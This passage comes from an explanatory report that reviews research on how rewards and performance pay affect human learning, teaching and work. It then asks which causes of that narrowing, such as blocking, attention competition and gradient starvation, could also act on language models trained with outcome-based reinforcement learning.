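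A larger experiment found no harm. Schwab and Somerville (2022), in *Raising the Stakes for Online Learning*, showed 106 young adults four short educational videos and asked 32 questions about them. Those who earned 50 cents per right answer and those who earned nothing extra both averaged 23.7. About a week later, on a surprise test with new questions, the paid group scored 19.8 and the unpaid group 18.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 50 people could earn money on two of the videos but not on the other two. They scored slightly higher on the paid videos, immediately (12.3 against 11.6 out of 16) and a week later (10.2 against 9.4). People apparently try harder when they can compare a paid task with an unpaid one, although they may also have tried less hard on the unpaid videos.

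In *Repeated extrinsic rewards following retrieval practice facilitate later memory* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2026), participants studied words paired with pictures, then saw some of the words again and tried to recall the pictures. After each attempt, coins appeared on the screen half the time, at random, so participants could not work for them. In one experiment, the same items earned coins in two rounds of practice. On the final test, participants recognised 65% of the pictures that had earned coins and 58% of the practised pictures that had not. Coins in only one of the rounds made no reliable difference. Rewards also did not help overall when the researchers pooled the three experiments with rewards and compared them with a fourth without. The evidence for a benefit therefore comes from one experiment with 32 people.

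This doesn't contradict the result with Swahili words, because the rewards worked differently. The students earning €1 per word knew about the money before they tried to remember, and only a right answer earned it, so they had reasons to worry and to guess. The coins came after the attempt, whether or not it had succeeded. They may strengthen a memory that someone has just recalled, but we can't tell from them how working for a reward changes the way people learn.

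### Paying people to know what they know

A reward can also depend on whether people judge their own learning correctly. In *Monitoring-Based Rewards Enhance Both Learning Performance and Metacognitive Monitoring Accuracy*, Liu, Kent and Briscoe (2025) asked students to learn the names of 40 Chinese medicines from pictures and to predict whether they would remember each one the next day. If students predicted that they would remember a name, they earned 2 yuan for remembering it and nothing for forgetting it. If they predicted that they would forget it, they earned 1 yuan for forgetting it and 0.5 yuan for remembering it.

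A student whose chance of remembering a name is p earns an average of 2p yuan by predicting success and 0.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p yuan by predicting failure, so predicting success pays better when p is above 0.4. The next day, students paid this way remembered 17.3 names on average, compared with 13.1 for students who simply earned 2 yuan per name, 14.0 for those who made predictions without a bonus, and 11.8 for those who did neither. One flaw in the scheme is that a student who has predicted failure and then remembers the name earns more by leaving the answer blank, but this would lower the group's score, so it can't explain why the group scored higher.

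The second experiment came closer to testing understanding. Four high-school classes of 60 students each studied ten unfamiliar mathematical theorems and applied them to ten new problems the next day. The class rewarded for accurate predictions solved an average of 5.9 problems, the class rewarded for right answers solved 4.3, and the two classes without rewards solved about 5.0 each. The gap between 4.3 and 5.0 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each scheme also had only one class, so the effect of the reward can't be separated from other differences between the classes. The reward schemes also differed in average payout, which in the experiment with medicines was 33.5 yuan for accurate predictions and 22.6 yuan for right answers.

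Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk*, found no such benefit. In two experiments with 128 and 129 people, everyone earned money for recalling words from a list of 60, and half could also gain or lose up to 5 cents per word depending on how accurately they predicted their recall. The extra reward did not improve recall, which was 36% with it and 39% without it in the first experiment, and 44% and 43% in the second. But it made people overconfident. Their predictions exceeded their recall by 14 and 9 percentage points, while the other groups' predictions were about right on average.

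Differences between the two studies might explain the conflict. Bröder and colleagues paid both groups for recall and tested them after about three minutes. Liu and colleagues waited a day before testing, and they suspect that their method helps less on an immediate test. The claim that rewarding accurate self-assessment improves understanding is promising but will remain unproven until someone repeats the classroom experiment with many classes.

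### The dispute over intrinsic motivation

Most of the argument about rewards concerns whether people still want to do a task once the reward is gone. In a typical experiment, only some people receive a reward for an interesting activity, such as drawing or solving puzzles, and then everyone is free to continue or stop. If the rewarded group spends less time on the activity, the reward has undermined their intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Motivation matters for understanding because a person who drops a subject stops learning about it, but time spent on an activity doesn't measure what the person understands.

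Eisenberger and Cameron called the harm from rewards largely a myth, relying on a 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce that combined the results of many studies. Praise increased the time people later chose to spend on a task by 0.38 standard deviations. Unexpected rewards made no difference, while expected tangible rewards, such as money, reduced that time by 0.25. When Cameron and Pierce divided the expected rewards by what people had to do for them, only rewards for simply taking part had a reliable effect, reducing time on the task by 0.29. Rewards for completing a task reduced it by 0.12 and rewards for doing well by 0.13, but either result could be due to chance.

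Deci, Koestner and Ryan reached the opposite conclusion in 1999 from 128 experiments on tasks that people already found interesting. They calculated that expected rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task by 0.40 standard deviations when given for taking part, 0.36 for completing the task and 0.28 for doing well. They agreed that praise tends to increase interest.

The two sides therefore disagree most about rewards for right answers. The earlier analysis did not detect harm, but it was too small to rule it out. It had only eight studies of rewards for completion and eight of rewards for quality. Its margin of error for completion ran from a reduction of 0.32 to an increase of 0.08, which includes effects close to the one that Deci and his colleagues reported. Eisenberger and Cameron's better argument is that most experiments gave a reward once and measured interest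 once. In the few studies that gave rewards repeatedly and then observed people over several unpaid sessions, lasting harm did not reliably appear.

### When more effort helps

Reviews of performance itself show a clearer pattern. A meta-analysis by Jenkins and colleagues, as reported by Bröder and colleagues, found that money increased the quantity of people's work but not its quality. In 2014, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford used data on more than 200,000 people and found that incentives better predicted the quantity of performance, while intrinsic motivation better predicted its quality. But much of that evidence is correlational, so it can't establish that incentives lower quality.

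Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies in 1999 and concluded that money improves performance when it makes people try harder and trying harder improves the result. Trying harder helps with many simple tasks, but a person using the wrong method may only use it more persistently. According to Ramm and colleagues, the cases in which money did harm all involved problem solving and judgement, including the candle problem.

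Some of these findings have much more evidence behind them than others. Many experiments since Luchins have shown that practising one method makes people overlook a better one, and large reviews support the effect of money on quantity. The claim that payment itself makes people miss a simpler method or an underlying rule depends mainly on a few experiments done on students decades ago. The findings on grades and main ideas, and on payment and forgetting, each come from one modest sample.

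A larger payment is unlikely to make up for a poor method. Enke and colleagues offered participants in Kenya roughly a month's income for correct answers to problems that commonly mislead people, such as probability questions where people tend to ignore how common something is. The participants spent longer on the problems, but their answers were barely more accurate.

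## What happens when schools and firms reward one measured result?

Most of those experiments gave people a single task, but a job usually consists of several duties, and an employer can measure only some of them. Around 1990, for example, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred an ordinary salary because they thought teachers would otherwise neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) turned this dispute into a general theory, the multitask model.

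Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that performance pay directs a worker's attention among different duties, as well as motivating the worker. They were trying to explain why performance pay is much less common than it should be if pay is mainly a compromise between motivating workers and protecting them from bad luck, as economists then thought.

### Ten hours and two duties

Suppose a worker has 10 hours a week to divide between a duty that the employer measures and one that the employer can't measure. The output of each duty is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The worker cares equally about both duties, but a bonus b makes the measured one worth more. The worker therefore maximises

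$$(1+b)\sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2}, \qquad e_1 + e_2 = 10,$$

where e<sub>1</sub> is the measured hours and e<sub>2</sub> the unmeasured ones. At the best split, moving a minute from one duty to the other gains nothing, which gives e<sub>1</sub>/e<sub>2</sub> = (1+b)².

| Bonus b | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Measured output | Unmeasured output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
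| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

An employer who looks only at the measured output sees it rise by a third, but the unmeasured output falls by more than half. If the two are equally valuable, the employer is worse off. The worker is still just as good at the unmeasured duty but spends less time on it.

Now suppose that every hour serves both duties, as when a well-prepared lesson raises test scores and also makes pupils more curious. The worker has nothing to divide and only chooses how many hours to work. If each hour costs the worker half a unit of satisfaction, the worker maximises

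$$(1+b)\sqrt{e} + \sqrt{e} - \tfrac{1}{2}e,$$

and the best choice is √e = 2 + b. As the bonus goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the hours go from 4 to 9 to 16, and the output of both duties goes from 2 to 3 to 4. A bonus of 2 cut the unmeasured output by more than half in the first case, and here it doubles it.

### When no bonus is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula covers everything between these two cases. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best bonus rate is

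$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

B<sub>1</sub> is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B<sub>2</sub> is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction comes from the worker's cost of effort and equals the unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If an hour of measured work is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work worth 16 an hour, the best bonus rate is 10 − 8 = 2. If it displaces a full hour, the best rate is −6, so the employer should discourage the measured work even though it is useful. When doing one kind of work makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the best rate is above 10.

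When an employer can't easily measure part of a job, it is sometimes best to pay no bonus for the rest. A homeowner could pay a builder extra for finishing on time, but can't easily measure the builder's attention to detail. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version of this case, the builder finds all types of work equally tiring, so any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort away from detail. If careless work is worthless to the homeowner, a fixed fee is best. This result assumes that people enjoy working up to a point, and so will do a fair amount of work without a bonus. Another remedy is to split the job, with one worker doing what the employer can measure and another doing the rest.

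The fast-food industry seems to follow this logic. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. Franchisees benefit if the restaurant becomes more valuable, so they have a reason to look after it, whereas a manager on commission might let it run down. But companies choose pay schemes for many reasons, so this pattern doesn't prove that a commission would have that effect.

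### Narrow goals

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2013) collected cases in which companies got the result they asked for and damaged something else. In the early 1990s the retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, two leading advocates of goal setting, replied that the article relied too much on anecdotes, as CBS News reported. The objection is fair for the Sears example, since nobody knows how many unnecessary repairs the staff would have made without the quota, but it is weaker against the experiments in the same article.

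In one of these, from 1990, Staw and Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph, supposedly for their business college's brochure, that contained both grammatical errors and blatant errors of content. Students who were simply told to do their best were more likely to correct both types than students told specifically to correct either the grammar or the content. A student with a grammar goal could therefore leave false information in the brochure. In this report's terms, the students with narrow goals presumably had the skill to spot the other errors but didn't use it, since similar students spotted them without such a goal.

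Setting a goal for quality as well as quantity doesn't always protect quality. In a 1992 experiment by Gilliland and Landis, people choosing stocks had a goal for each. When both goals were difficult, they sacrificed quality to reach the quantity goal. Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that people favour whichever goal is easier to reach and measure.

Staw and Boettger could detect the narrowing only because they counted both types of error. Researchers use the same method in schools when they give pupils a second test that teachers aren't rewarded for. If teachers take time away from other work to prepare pupils for the rewarded test, scores on the second test should fall. If they only add coaching for the rewarded test, scores on the second should stay the same. If they teach better in general, scores on both should rise.

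### Test scores that rise faster than learning

A test covers only a sample of a subject. Scores on it are informative because pupils who can answer those questions can usually answer similar ones, but this stops being true if teachers prepare pupils for the questions that tend to appear. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob defines test score inflation as larger gains on "high-stakes" exams, which have consequences for pupils or schools, than on "low-stakes" ones. He found considerable inflation in several American states by comparing gains on their own tests with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes national test.

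The testing expert Daniel Koretz estimated that a teacher-incentive programme in Kentucky raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations but had much smaller effects on another test (cited in Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, *Teacher Incentives*, 2010). A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

Such comparisons can be hard to interpret, as they are for Chicago. In the mid-1990s the city began holding back pupils who failed the multiple-choice Iowa Test of Basic Skills and putting schools with poor scores on probation. Jacob's *High Stakes in Chicago*, in Education Next, compares the results with predictions based on earlier trends and changes in the pupil population. By 2000, scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than predicted in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading, while scores in similar Midwestern cities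 had hardly changed.

Chicago's pupils also took a state exam that had no direct consequences. Scores on it rose by about as much over the decade, which suggests that pupils had learned more. But in two of the three grades the improvement had begun before the new policy and did not speed up afterwards, which suggests that the policy raised scores only on the test that had consequences. Jacob thinks the data don't settle whether the policy improved learning. The state exam put more weight on problem solving and the Iowa test more on calculation, and pupils may have tried harder on the Iowa test because a low score could make them repeat a grade.

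He therefore looked at individual questions on the Iowa test. Pupils improved by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on calculation, but only 4.3 on problem solving. In reading, they improved by about 5 points on every type of question. More of them also answered every question, but guessing explained only a small part of the gains. Mathematics teachers had apparently concentrated on the skills that filled most of the test and were easiest to teach.

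Koretz has argued that a higher score matters only if it shows greater mastery of the whole subject. Jacob objects that a child who has learned to add fractions has still learned something. Both points matter here, because a gain in one skill that doesn't extend to others is different from a loss. In Chicago, pupils' problem solving improved, but less than their calculation.

Schools can also raise their results without teaching pupils more. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) used suspicious answer patterns in Chicago to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. The frequency of cheating responded strongly even to small changes in incentives. Figlio and Winicki (2005) found that some Virginia school districts served higher-calorie lunches on the days of important tests. A target can also distort which pupils get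 help. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) point out that when only the number of pupils above a pass mark counts, teachers have little reason to give extra help to pupils far above or below it.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

An experiment in Kenya avoided some of Chicago's problems by comparing schools chosen at random. In 1998 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 out of 100 struggling primary schools. The prizes, which included suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth 21% to 43% of a typical monthly salary. They went to all the teachers of grades 4 to 8 in the schools with the best or most improved average scores on government exams. The charity also gave pupils its own exam, which had no effect on the prizes. Glewwe and colleagues report these differences between the two groups of schools, in standard deviations:

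| | First year | Second year | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score used to award prizes | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.03 |
| Government exams (rewarded) | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Charity's exam (not rewarded) | +0.05 | −0.02 | no comparable data |

In the two years with prizes, the top row is higher than the second because of how the charity scored pupils who missed an exam. To stop schools from leaving weak pupils out of the exams, the charity gave absent pupils 15 out of 100 in most subjects, less than the 25 or so they could expect from guessing. A school could therefore improve its score by getting more pupils to sit the exams, even if they learned nothing. In the second year, participation was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools, which accounts for about two-thirds of their advantage on the prize score.

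The rest came from higher exam scores, apparently helped by coaching. Head teachers in the prize schools reported more extra sessions for exam preparation, where teachers tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. But teachers in these schools still missed about a fifth of school days, as teachers did in schools without prizes, and they set no more homework. The government exams were almost entirely multiple choice, while the charity's exam in the second year mostly asked pupils to write in an answer. On the harder part of the charity's English test, the prize schools did relatively better on multiple-choice questions than on written ones, although only four questions in that part were multiple choice.

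The evidence suggests that the gains were narrow but does not prove it. The effects on the two exams in the second year were not statistically significantly different from each other, and too many pupils had left by the third year to tell whether the gains lasted. There was no sign that the prizes did harm, since scores on the unrewarded exam stayed about the same. The teachers seem to have added some coaching to their usual work without taking much time from anything else.

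### Bonuses that raised broad learning in India

A larger experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a much better result. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 rural primary schools. In 100 of them, teachers earned bonuses for their own pupils' improvement in mathematics and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the school's average improvement, and the remaining 100 had no bonuses. Teachers received 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement, and the average bonus was about 3% of annual pay. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools outscored those in the schools without bonuses by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which did not count toward the bonuses.

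The programme continued in half of the bonus schools. In *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan (2011) followed pupils who spent all five years of primary school in those schools. Pupils whose teachers earned individual bonuses scored 0.54 standard deviations higher in mathematics, 0.35 higher in language, 0.52 higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies than pupils in the comparison schools. They also did better on both new and repeated questions, on both written and multiple-choice answers, and on questions designed to test understanding. Coaching for particular questions is very unlikely to explain all of these gains.

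To explain why bonuses might work in India, Muralidharan and Sundararaman use a simple version of the multitask model. A teacher spends t<sub>1</sub> hours on ordinary good teaching and t<sub>2</sub> hours on exam drill, and pupils learn

$$H = f_1 t_1 + f_2 t_2.$$

A bonus for test scores may shift hours from teaching to drill, but it may also lead teachers to work more hours in total. Suppose an hour of teaching adds 1 unit of learning, and the bonus moves five hours to drill. If an hour of drill adds 0.9 units, students lose 0.5 units from the shift, and one extra hour of drill more than makes up for it. If an hour of drill adds only 0.2 units, they lose 4 units, and it would take 20 extra hours of drill to make up for it.

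Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that India is closer to the first case. Exams are so central to its schools that preparing for them differs little from ordinary teaching. Teachers also had plenty of room to do more. An earlier national study had found a quarter of them absent on any given day and fewer than half engaged in teaching. The bonuses did not improve attendance, but teachers taught more when they were present. Social Programs That Work, which reviews evidence on social policy, warns that the result may not apply where teachers already work hard. Experiments with performance pay in New York and Tennessee found no effect on pupils' learning.

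Low effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kenyan teachers were absent nearly as often. How the two programmes paid teachers may matter more. A Kenyan teacher shared responsibility for the school's average and might win nothing for a small improvement, whereas an Indian teacher with an individual bonus earned more for every extra point. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a weak, shared incentive may encourage easy ways of raising scores, while a strong individual one may make better teaching worthwhile. The Indian results partly support this. After two years the gain was 0.28 standard deviations with individual bonuses and 0.15 with shared ones, and pupils who spent five years in schools with shared bonuses did not score significantly higher than those in the comparison schools.

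The tests also differed. The Kenyan tests were mostly multiple choice, while the Indian tests included written answers and questions about concepts. Indian teachers who wanted higher scores therefore had more reason to teach for understanding.

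## Which causes of narrowing in people could also act on a neural network?

Experiments on rats, pupils and teachers bear on language models only if something that narrows them also happens during the training of a network. The argument from people to models has four steps:

1. Rewarding results sometimes makes people notice or understand less.
2. It does so through particular causes, such as arousal or the discovery of a cue that works.
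3. At least one of these causes also operates when outcome-based reward changes a network's parameters.
4. Outcome-based reward should therefore narrow a network wherever that cause operates.

Evidence from psychology and economics supports the first two steps, but less strongly than critics of rewards often suggest. The third step is a claim about training algorithms, so experiments on people can't settle it. It holds for some causes of narrowing but not others.

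### Arousal and lost enjoyment

Arousal changes what an animal takes in while it works for a reward. Nothing comparable happens to a language model during RLVR. The checker scores an attempt only after the model has written it, so the reward can't affect what the model reads during that attempt. A larger reward doesn't produce anything like arousal either. In the original version of GRPO, a reward of 10 for a right answer gives the same advantages as a reward of 1, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the difference. Without that division, a larger reward works like a larger step size.

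Lost enjoyment has no clear counterpart in a neural network either. The experiments on intrinsic motivation measured what people chose to do with their free time, but a language model has no free time and responds to whatever prompts its developers supply. Developers can drop a subject from training, but that is their decision, so it belongs under Sutskever's explanation about the choice of tasks.

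### Competition for attention and parameters

In the multitask model, a bonus for one duty leads a worker to spend less time on another. A network can face a similar trade-off because its attention weights have a fixed total and its skills share parameters. Attending more to one part of the input means attending less to others, and improving one skill can weaken another.

An experiment with simulated cars shows that rewards can redirect attention weights. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) compared three driving agents that had the same network design and the same training data from real traffic, but different rewards. At each step an agent receives 280 tokens, including 200 that describe the road, 40 that describe other road users and 10 that describe the planned route. The "basic" reward penalised collisions, leaving the road and running red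 lights. The "minimal" reward added a bonus for progress and a penalty for leaving the route. The "complete" reward kept all of these terms and added others for comfort, speeding and near-collisions.

| Reward | Driving accuracy | Attention to the route | Attention to the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.7% | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| Minimal | 97.3% | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| Complete | 97.4% | 16.4% | 52.1% |

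The accuracy scores are too close to reveal the differences in attention. Attention to the route fell from 33.5% to 16.4%, as the multitask model predicts, because other things now earned rewards too, while the reward for following the route stayed the same. Attention to other road users rose from 4.2% to 5.6%.

The evidence is thin, however. The attention figures come from one trained network per reward. They cover 50 scenarios of a few seconds each for the minimal and complete rewards, but only three for the basic one. The rewards scored every moment of a drive, so they were not outcome-based. Benabdelouahad and colleagues didn't delete the route from the input to see whether the driving changed, so the study measures attention weights, not whether the driving depended on the route.

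The same agents provide a weak test of whether threat narrows attention. Under Easterbrook's rule, attention should concentrate on fewer things as a collision approaches. In the agent trained with the complete reward, attention instead spread out slightly, moving from the road, which usually gets the most, towards other road users. The entropy of attention, which measures how evenly the agent divided it among five categories of token, rose from 1.77 to 1.80 bits, out of a possible 2.32.

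Competition for shared parameters can be more damaging, because it can erode a feature that keeps appearing in the input without being useful. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports an experiment on 30 small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The researchers first trained each network to suppress one feature in its output, then trained only the 15 other outputs. The size of the feature's encoding fell from 0.2 to 0.0025 when the feature still appeared in the input, but did not change when the feature never appeared. The feature apparently faded because it interfered with the outputs still being trained. The paper does not claim that this always happens, and a language model is far larger and more entangled.

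A network's parameters are only partly like a worker's hours. A worker can resume a dropped duty the next week, but a change to the parameters lasts until further training reverses it. Shared parameters can also spread an improvement, which may be why mathematics training improved programming in the experiment by Yin and colleagues.

### A cue that already works

Learned inattention, which kept the berry gatherer in a learning trap, has a much closer counterpart in neural networks. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 rule for conditioning in animals shows how one successful cue can stop a learner from learning about another.

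Suppose a tone, cue A, regularly comes before food. V<sub>A</sub> is the strength of the animal's association between the tone and the food, and λ is the greatest strength that the food can support. In the version that Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, sets out, each trial closes a fixed fraction k of the gap:

$$\Delta V_A = k(\lambda - V_A).$$

If a light, cue B, appears together with the tone, both cues learn from the same error, the gap between λ and their combined strength:

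$$\Delta V_A = \Delta V_B = k\big(\lambda - (V_A + V_B)\big).$$

Take λ = 1 and k = 0.5, and start with the tone alone. Its strength goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, then to 0.875. Now add the light. The remaining error is 0.125, so on the first joint trial the light gains

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.875) = 0.0625.$$

If the light had appeared alone before food, it would have gained 0.5 on its first trial, eight times what it gained alongside the tone. More joint trials wouldn't increase the light's value, because the tone also gains 0.0625 and reaches 0.9375, so the two cues add up to exactly 1 and no error remains. A smaller k would slow learning, but the light would still end up at 0.0625.

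This is blocking, which Leon Kamin demonstrated in animals in 1968. The rule also explains overshadowing. If the tone and light are both new and always appear together, they share the error and each stops at 0.5, whereas either alone would approach 1.

The rule carries over to networks because it is gradient descent on a very small network. Let x<sub>A</sub> and x<sub>B</sub> equal 1 when a cue is present and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be half the squared error:

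$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\lambda - V_A x_A - V_B x_B)^2.$$

Its slope with respect to V<sub>B</sub> is −(λ − V<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>x<sub>B</sub>)x<sub>B</sub>, so a step of size k downhill gives the rule above, which engineers call the Widrow–Hoff delta rule. According to *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, a 1995 review, researchers came to judge network models of learning by whether they matched the Rescorla–Wagner model, and often used the delta rule to make them match.

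The rule may describe simple networks better than animals. Its equations require the associative strengths of two cues presented together to change by the same amount, but Rescorla warned that they do not always do so. Schmidt and De Houwer found no blocking in people who learned the relationships incidentally.

Reinforcement learning has no fixed target λ, but the success rate has a similar effect. Suppose a model chooses the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−v</sup>), where v is the combined strength of the cues in the prompt. The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to the strength of any cue present is

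$$\frac{dp}{dv} = p(1-p).$$

The slope is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, and 0.0475 when it succeeds 95% of the time. A model that already gets 95% right by using one cue therefore learns about a second cue roughly a fifth as fast as a model that gets half right. The slope is also small when the model almost always fails, so the model learns little from a string of failures, unlike an animal following the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

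The equations so far describe what a learner associates with a reward, but not what it attends to. Psychologists' models of learned attention add an adjustable attention weight for each cue. In *Why Shared Attention Vectors Fail*, Dome (2026) points out that several of these models adjust the weights by gradient descent on error. In Dome's simulations, a single weight per cue fell to zero when the model had to predict several outcomes, because training mostly lowered the weight of a cue that helped with one outcome but not the others. Using separate weights for each outcome solved the problem. A transformer computes new attention weights for each context, so it should be less prone to this collapse.

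### Gradient starvation

Researchers have found a similar effect in larger networks. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the idea into a general theory, which *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) builds on.

A network learning to classify images has a low loss on an image once it gives the right class a high probability, whichever feature it uses. Images that it already classifies confidently add almost nothing to the gradient, and the remaining features may then never get enough signal for the network to learn them. To state this exactly, let s<sub>1</sub> be the strength of feature 1 in the training data, and let z<sub>2</sub>* be the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature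 2 if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

meaning that a stronger feature 1 leaves the network less responsive to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two classes and two features whose learning is linked.

In its test with coloured digits, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test. A network trained on the same digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test, close to the maximum of 75%, since a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. So a network could learn the shapes, but it relied on colour instead when colour was available. Penalising very confident outputs stopped the error from disappearing and raised the test score to 68.4% without removing the colours.

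The paper illustrates the problem with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can predict every move in the book by learning either chess or the arrows. Learning the arrows does no harm in itself, but once the network relies on them, nothing pushes it to learn chess, so chess remains a skill it has not learned. Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature works just as well on new data, because ignoring weaker features then protects the network from fitting noise.

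The networks in these experiments learned from labels, so starvation can occur without rewards. But a shortcut has a larger effect when only the final answer earns a reward, because a cue that gives away the answer can then remove the entire training signal. If the model is instead trained to predict a full worked solution, the same cue removes the error only on the answer itself, and the model still has to predict every step before it.

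A network may also represent a feature without using it. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid textures over photographs and varied how often the texture matched the object's class. They left six pretrained image networks unchanged and trained a simple classifier on each one's output, plus one on the raw pixels. They then tested the classifiers on pictures whose texture pointed to the wrong class. On average, the classifiers identified 57% of the objects if textures had matched only at chance level in training, and 11% if textures had always matched. The pretrained networks were the same in both cases, so their outputs still contained the information about the objects. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also separates learning the shortcut from forgetting the real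 feature, and locates much of the forgetting in a network's last layer, although no single part accounts for the whole effect.

### Earlier goals in a maze

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for similar effects in agents that learn from rewards. Their agents moved through small, randomly generated mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Since this was the only object in the maze, an agent could succeed by pursuing red things, crosses or both. Brown and Young trained 108 agents, each on a different sequence of one or two goals. They then tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

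Some features influenced the agents' preferences more than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the walls were also black. Agents also kept pursuing goals from the first stage of training. One trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds.

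Blocking appeared when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. Instead, the agent trained on both goals developed a stronger preference for red. In some of these cases, performance didn't dip when the goal changed, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

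Brown and Young describe all this with a model that resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level. In a simplified version where all features are equally noticeable and the level is 1, training on a red diamond brings red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross then starts with a value of 0.5, so only 0.5 is left for its two features to share:

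| | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After the red cross as well | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| After the red cross alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The second row shows all the main effects. Diamond keeps its value, red gains more, and cross reaches only half the value it would have reached alone.

However, a version of the model that ignored the order of the goals fitted the behaviour almost as well, with an error of 0.153 compared with 0.151. A version that considered only the latest goal had a clearly higher error of 0.204. Which goals an agent had trained on therefore mattered much more than their order, and blocking explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The study also used a single type of network with 4.8 million parameters, starting from random values, and trained each agent only once.

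### How much can one bit change?

A pass-or-fail score contains very little information, which may limit the harm it can do. If a model passes with probability p, learning the result provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model passes half the time, and falls to 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pretraining, where each token offers up to about 16 bits at the start and perhaps 3 bits later. An attempt of 10,000 tokens that earns one pass-or-fail score gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) cites an estimate by John Schulman of Thinking Machines that training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yields at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on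 that developers commonly train in place of a whole model has about 3 million parameters, which is ample room to store that information.

The low information in a score makes detailed overwriting of a model's knowledge unlikely, but it does not rule out neglect or accidental damage. Replacing a model's knowledge of Chinese history with equally detailed knowledge of something else would require far more information than the scores supply. Narrowing requires very little. One bit is enough to select one of two methods, and ten bits can select one of 1,024. If training then makes the model use the selected method every time, the others disappear from its answers. Damage requires even less, because a random change to the parameters contains no information about any task and can still ruin a skill.

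The Initiative's article draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same numbers. It suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it practises, but that these gains will spread less to other areas than those from pretraining did. The model would then fail to learn some skills, but would not lose any it already had. The article also notes that partial credit can supply more than one bit, and that many of the bits in web text are of little use.

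### Rewards after broad learning

The largest difference between people and language models is when the rewards arrive. Bahrick's participants were seeing the coloured shapes for the first time, and the agents in the maze began with random parameters. A language model has already learned from an enormous range of text before it receives its first reward.

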